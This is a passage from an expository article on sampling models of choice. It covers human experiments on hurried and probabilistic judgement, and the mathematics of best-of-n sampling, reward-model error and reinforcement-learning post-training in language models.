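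An agent can avoid getting stuck by occasionally proposing a fresh draw from the whole prior. In the row of 11 options, a chain at the left end would move to the right end after about 11 fresh draws. But if the right end had a prior probability of one in a million, the move would take about a million draws, because the agent would again be waiting for a rare option to come up by chance.

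## Evidence from people and language models

If a decision-maker samples from a prior, choices made with little deliberation should stay close to the prior, and reaching a target further from the prior should take more draws. Experiments on people mainly test the first prediction, because researchers can observe the choices but not the draws. Researchers can test both predictions on language models, because they can count the draws and calculate how probable each answer was.

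### Logic puzzles against the clock

In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) tested the choice formula on 30 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants were given puzzles, each a logical formula disguised as a ring of six patches. Each patch showed black or white circles in some of three positions, and participants had to set three central colours so that every patch matched them in at least one position. Exactly one of the eight possible settings solved each puzzle.

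Participants practised on four puzzles for 90 trials of ten seconds each. They then did 285 test trials, each lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They did not know how long a trial would last, but a cue appeared one second before the end. They could change their answer until time ran out. A single puzzle appeared in about half the test trials. One in 19 test trials used an unpractised fifth puzzle, which was the most common puzzle with its colours inverted.

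Ortega and Stocker fitted the choice formula to each participant's answers. The prior probability Q(y) is how often the participant gave answer y over all the test trials. The inverse temperature α depends only on the time limit, and the utilities depend only on the puzzle. The average fit error, measured as a KL divergence, was 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for a softmax rule, which has no prior.

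As α falls, softmax choices spread evenly over the eight answers, while the formula with a prior returns to the participant's habits. With less time, participants' choices moved towards their overall pattern, as the formula with a prior predicts. That pattern favoured the solution to the most common puzzle and the all-black and all-white settings. The fitted α rose roughly with the logarithm of the time limit. The correct answer had the highest fitted utility for the practised puzzles, but the utilities were fairly flat for the unpractised puzzle, so people had not worked out that they could invert a familiar solution. The evidence on the unpractised puzzle is weak, because each person saw it only 15 times and the analysis added one to every count, which flattens the estimates.

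The experiment is good evidence that a model of hurried choice needs a prior, but much weaker evidence about how people reach their choices. Suppose a participant either solves the puzzle, with probability s, or runs out of time and answers from habit. The correct answer then has probability s + (1 − s)Q(y), and the wrong answers keep their relative frequencies from the prior. The choice formula gives the same probabilities if all the wrong answers have equal utility. If the prior probability of the correct answer is 1/8 and s is 20, 50 and 80 percent at the three time limits, the product of α and the utility difference is 1.1, 2.2 and 3.5. The product therefore rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time, even though this participant never accepts or rejects anything at random.

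The fitted utilities do not quite match this simple alternative, because participants avoided the most common answer when it was wrong. But someone who solved part of the puzzle and ruled out some answers could produce that pattern too.

The logarithmic rise in α doesn't establish rejection sampling either. If the number of draws is proportional to time, α would rise in proportion to time for a sampler with evenly spread utilities and the right aspiration level. A logarithmic rise would fit a sampler whose aspiration level is above the best available utility, but three time limits are too few to distinguish a logarithm from other curves that flatten out. The puzzles were also too easy to reach the range where exponential growth in the number of draws matters. A sampler whose prior matched the frequencies of the four practised solutions would need four draws on average to find the right one,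 and one with a uniform prior over all eight answers would need eight.

### Posterior sampling in human judgement

Researchers have more often studied whether people act on samples from a posterior. Vul and colleagues, for example, argued for making decisions from a single sample. In *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010) studied more than 100 people who located flashes and sounds. To do this well, a person has to infer whether the flash and the sound came from the same object. People might average over both possibilities, commit to the more likely one, or choose each in proportion to its probability. The last strategy, called probability matching, is what acting on one posterior sample would produce, and it described most participants best.

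Sensory noise can also produce matching, and repeating the same stimulus is one way to distinguish it from sampling. If the posterior probabilities of two answers are 60 and 40 percent, someone who draws a fresh sample each time will give the same answer twice only 52 percent of the time. Someone who always picks the likelier answer will repeat it unless noise changes the evidence. Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, showed people each block of trials twice and found that practised observers were more consistent than posterior matching predicts. This counts against the idea that practised observers draw a single sample for each perceptual decision, though an observer who combines many samples would also answer consistently.

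Sampling could also explain errors in probability judgements. With only two samples, the share of samples in which an event occurs can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) propose in *The Bayesian Sampler* that people moderate such extreme estimates with a general-purpose prior. One version works like adding an imaginary success and failure to the samples, which turns the three estimates into 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For an event with probability 0.9, the average judgement is then 0.70.

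A rival theory, probability theory plus noise, holds that people count remembered instances but sometimes misread them. If they misread a quarter of the instances, the average judgement is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, which is also 0.70. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the two theories using average judgements of single events.

People's successive guesses depend on one another, unlike the rejection sampler's draws. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, explain this with a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. *Noise in Cognition* describes how a mind that samples this way might answer different questions about a cloud of dots. The average of the samples estimates the number of dots, the share of samples above 25 gives the probability that there are more than 25, and the number of samples determines the response time.

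In the main alternatives to sampling models, the noise comes from the incoming evidence. In the sequential probability ratio test, a decision-maker adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. The basic version predicts the same distribution of response times for correct and incorrect answers, but experiments find that the distributions differ. Drift diffusion models relax its assumptions and fit choices and response times well, so the case for sampling depends on whether it can explain many kinds of judgement with one process.

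The effect of time pressure supported the theory in the puzzle experiment, but the result is different in causal reasoning. People often treat two effects of a known cause as evidence for each other, and often fail to lower their belief in one cause after learning that another was present. According to one theory, the Mutation Sampler, both errors come from taking too few samples from a biased starting point. Tighter deadlines should then make the errors worse, but *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* found that they did not.

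Even where a sampling model fits well, it can be hard to tell what distribution people are sampling from. *Fast and Accurate Learning When Making Discrete Numerical Estimates* found that very few participants gave the mean or the most probable value of the posterior. Most seemed to draw one or more samples, but averaging several samples looks much like drawing one sample from a posterior raised to a power. None of these experiments measured how many prior samples it takes to produce one posterior sample, which is the number rejection sampling theory is about.

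### Language models that keep the best of n answers

For language models, the prior is a known distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats the model before adjustment as the prior and a reward for good answers as evidence. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) uses the choice posterior as the target. Its utility is the score from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

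The most common way to move towards it is best-of-n sampling, in which the model draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. How far this moves the output from the prior follows from the ranks of the answers. Let u be the share of prior draws that score below a given answer. If there are no ties, u is evenly spread between 0 and 1 under the prior, and the highest of n draws has density nu^(n−1). This density is also the density ratio, so the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm:

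KL = ln n + (n − 1) E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. The divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats, at n = 16 and 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

Many papers used this formula as the exact divergence for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, because a language model has a finite set of possible answers and can draw the same one twice. If a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the score is higher for 1, the divergence can never exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats), but the formula grows without limit as n increases. When no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 16 answers and a δ of one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats. Long answers usually have very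 low probabilities, and *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) concludes that the divergence is almost equal to the bound for real language models.

No rule for choosing among n draws can move the output more than ln n nats from the prior, so other ways of selecting can't get much further than best-of-n. Reaching a target 30 nats away takes at least e^30, or about 10^13, draws, which is about 340 years at a thousand answers a second. Best-of-n falls about one nat short of the limit, so it needs nearly three times as many draws. Thirty nats is not an extreme distance for text. An answer of 300 tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, is that far away if the target differs from the prior by an average of 0.1 nats per token.

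Within this limit, best-of-n makes efficient use of its divergence from the prior. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared it with the choice posterior at the same KL divergence. For random distributions over more than 1,000 options and n up to 1,000, the two were never more than 0.01 nats apart.

Best-of-n has no fixed target, though. Faria and Smith estimate that if scores are normally distributed, it behaves roughly like a choice posterior whose α grows with the square root of ln n. Their formula gives an α of 1.6 for 16 draws and 4.8 for a million, in units of one over the standard deviation of the scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) keeps α fixed by choosing among the n answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(αU). The KL divergence of the target from the output is then at most ln(1 + χ²/n), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence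 of the target from the prior. For the café diner, this bound is 0.07 nats with 16 draws.

The number of draws a real task needs depends on how often the prior produces good answers. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define the coverage profile at N as the probability that an answer drawn from the target has a density ratio of at least N. They prove that when the score is a reliable check for success, this probability determines how far best-of-N falls short of the target. If only the KL divergence is known, the best general guarantee for an error of ε requires about exp(KL/ε) answers. The bounds for approximate rejection sampling have the same form.

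That guarantee is often far too pessimistic for text, because the divergence of whole answers tends to grow with their length. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence rose in proportion to problem length, but the coverage profile did not change and best-of-N still worked. In another of their experiments, the divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted best-of-N success better than KL divergence did.

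Coverage depends on the target's probabilities, which researchers usually don't know. *TailSFT* (2026) therefore uses a practical measure, pass@N, which is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N tries. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each try needs about 1/p tries, like a rejection sampler that accepts only correct answers.

### When the score is imperfect

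Pass@N assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. A reward model makes mistakes, and more draws give best-of-n more chances to find one. Suppose that 10 percent of a model's answers are correct and that one in a thousand is wrong but gets a higher score than any correct answer. The chance that best-of-n returns a correct answer is

0.999^n − 0.899^n

This rises from 10 percent for a single answer to 95 percent at n = 44. It then falls to 37 percent at n = 1,000 and 0.03 percent at n = 8,192.

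*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* bounds the loss in true reward compared with a good target policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

C/N + ε√N

Here C is the average density ratio under the target and ε is the typical error of the score on answers from the prior. The first term shrinks as N grows because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as probable as it was under the prior, including answers whose scores are too high. The best N is of order (C/ε)^(2/3), but a user rarely knows C or ε.

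The paper's remedy is a rejection sampler whose target uses a chi-squared penalty in the free energy instead of a KL penalty, so an answer's density ratio rises linearly rather than exponentially with its score. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty has weight β, the largest density ratio, which sets the number of draws needed, is about 1/β. For β = 0.1, the sampler needs around 10 draws, whereas the KL version can need up to exp(10), or about 22,000. This exponential is an upper limit on the KL version's density ratio, not a lower limit as the paper states, because the normalizing constant Z is at least 1 when no score is negative. With evenly spread scores, the KL version would also need only about 10 draws.

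The table shows results for Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 answers per problem. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to a single answer.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-n | Rejection sampler |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
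| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, drawing thousands of answers and keeping the highest-scoring one was worse than drawing a single answer. The rejection sampler had no advantage with the two strongest reward models.

Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that the case against best-of-n depends on measuring success by average reward. They instead measure the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the chosen answer to one from the base model. By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but too large an n still does harm. They propose drawing N answers and picking one at random from the top 1/M by score, which is a threshold rule like that of Simon's house seller. The density ratio then stays at about M or below however large N becomes.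 In the invented example, choosing from the top tenth would approach 99 percent accuracy as N grows, because only one in a hundred of those answers is a high-scoring mistake.

Faria and Smith avoid the problem by holding α fixed and running a Markov chain. At each step, the program cuts the current answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new answer based on the change in score, with a correction for length. In their mathematics tests, accuracy kept improving with more computation, while the accuracy of best-of-n eventually fell. A fixed α limits how far the output can move towards overrated answers, but it does not correct the scores.

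### Training to change the prior

Best-of-n repeats its search for every question, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model so that its first draw is more likely to be a good answer. With a KL penalty, the training objective is the free energy, and Korbak and Perez show that maximising it amounts to fitting the model to the posterior. They also show that without the penalty, training would eventually leave the model producing only the highest-scoring answers.

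In one set of experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, or about 1.6 million answers in total. If the trained model did as well with one answer as the original did with 16, it would save 15 answers per question. After about 109,000 questions, it would have saved as many answers as training used, ignoring the computation for updating the network.

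Training also requires this search, because it can only reinforce good answers that the model already produces. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a simplified language model with one correct answer per question. If the base model gives that answer with probability p, training needs a number of scored answers that grows like 1/p. This number can be exponential in the length of the answer when the base model does little better than random guessing. Rewarding the model token by token as it writes removes this exponential growth, just as a click after each correct digit helps the thief with the combination lock.

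Even a model that starts with good coverage may lose it during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that getting and staying within ε of the best reward can take a number of training steps exponential in 1/√ε, with or without a KL penalty.

Training can also make a model worse at finding rare answers. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5 percent of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90 percent of the time and the other four 0.1 percent of the time. Its accuracy on one try rises from 5 to 54 percent, but with 256 tries at each problem it solves 69 percent of the problems on average, while the base model solves nearly all of them.

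Recent experiments often show this pattern. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a trained version of Qwen3-4B led its base model by 8 to 10 percentage points with up to 64 tries, but at 256 tries both solved about 61.5 percent of the problems. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the gap narrowed similarly on factual questions and concluded that training mostly makes rarely produced facts easier to recall. Cheng and colleagues most often found that training raised accuracy on one try but lowered coverage at 1,024 tries, especially in mathematics.

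There are exceptions, mostly where the base model rarely succeeds. Cheng and colleagues found that training Qwen3-14B on mathematics raised its success rate on BoxNet, a planning task, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one try and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning solved about 73 percent of competitive programming problems within 256 tries and kept a clear lead over the version before that training. The paper concludes that training let the model find solutions that the earlier version could not find with any number of tries.

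A test with 256 tries cannot establish that, because a solution with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear in only 2.5 percent of such tests. The same problem affects Cheng and colleagues' finding that 13 percent of a trained model's answers used a strategy absent from 16 answers by the base model. A strategy that the base model uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44 percent of the time.
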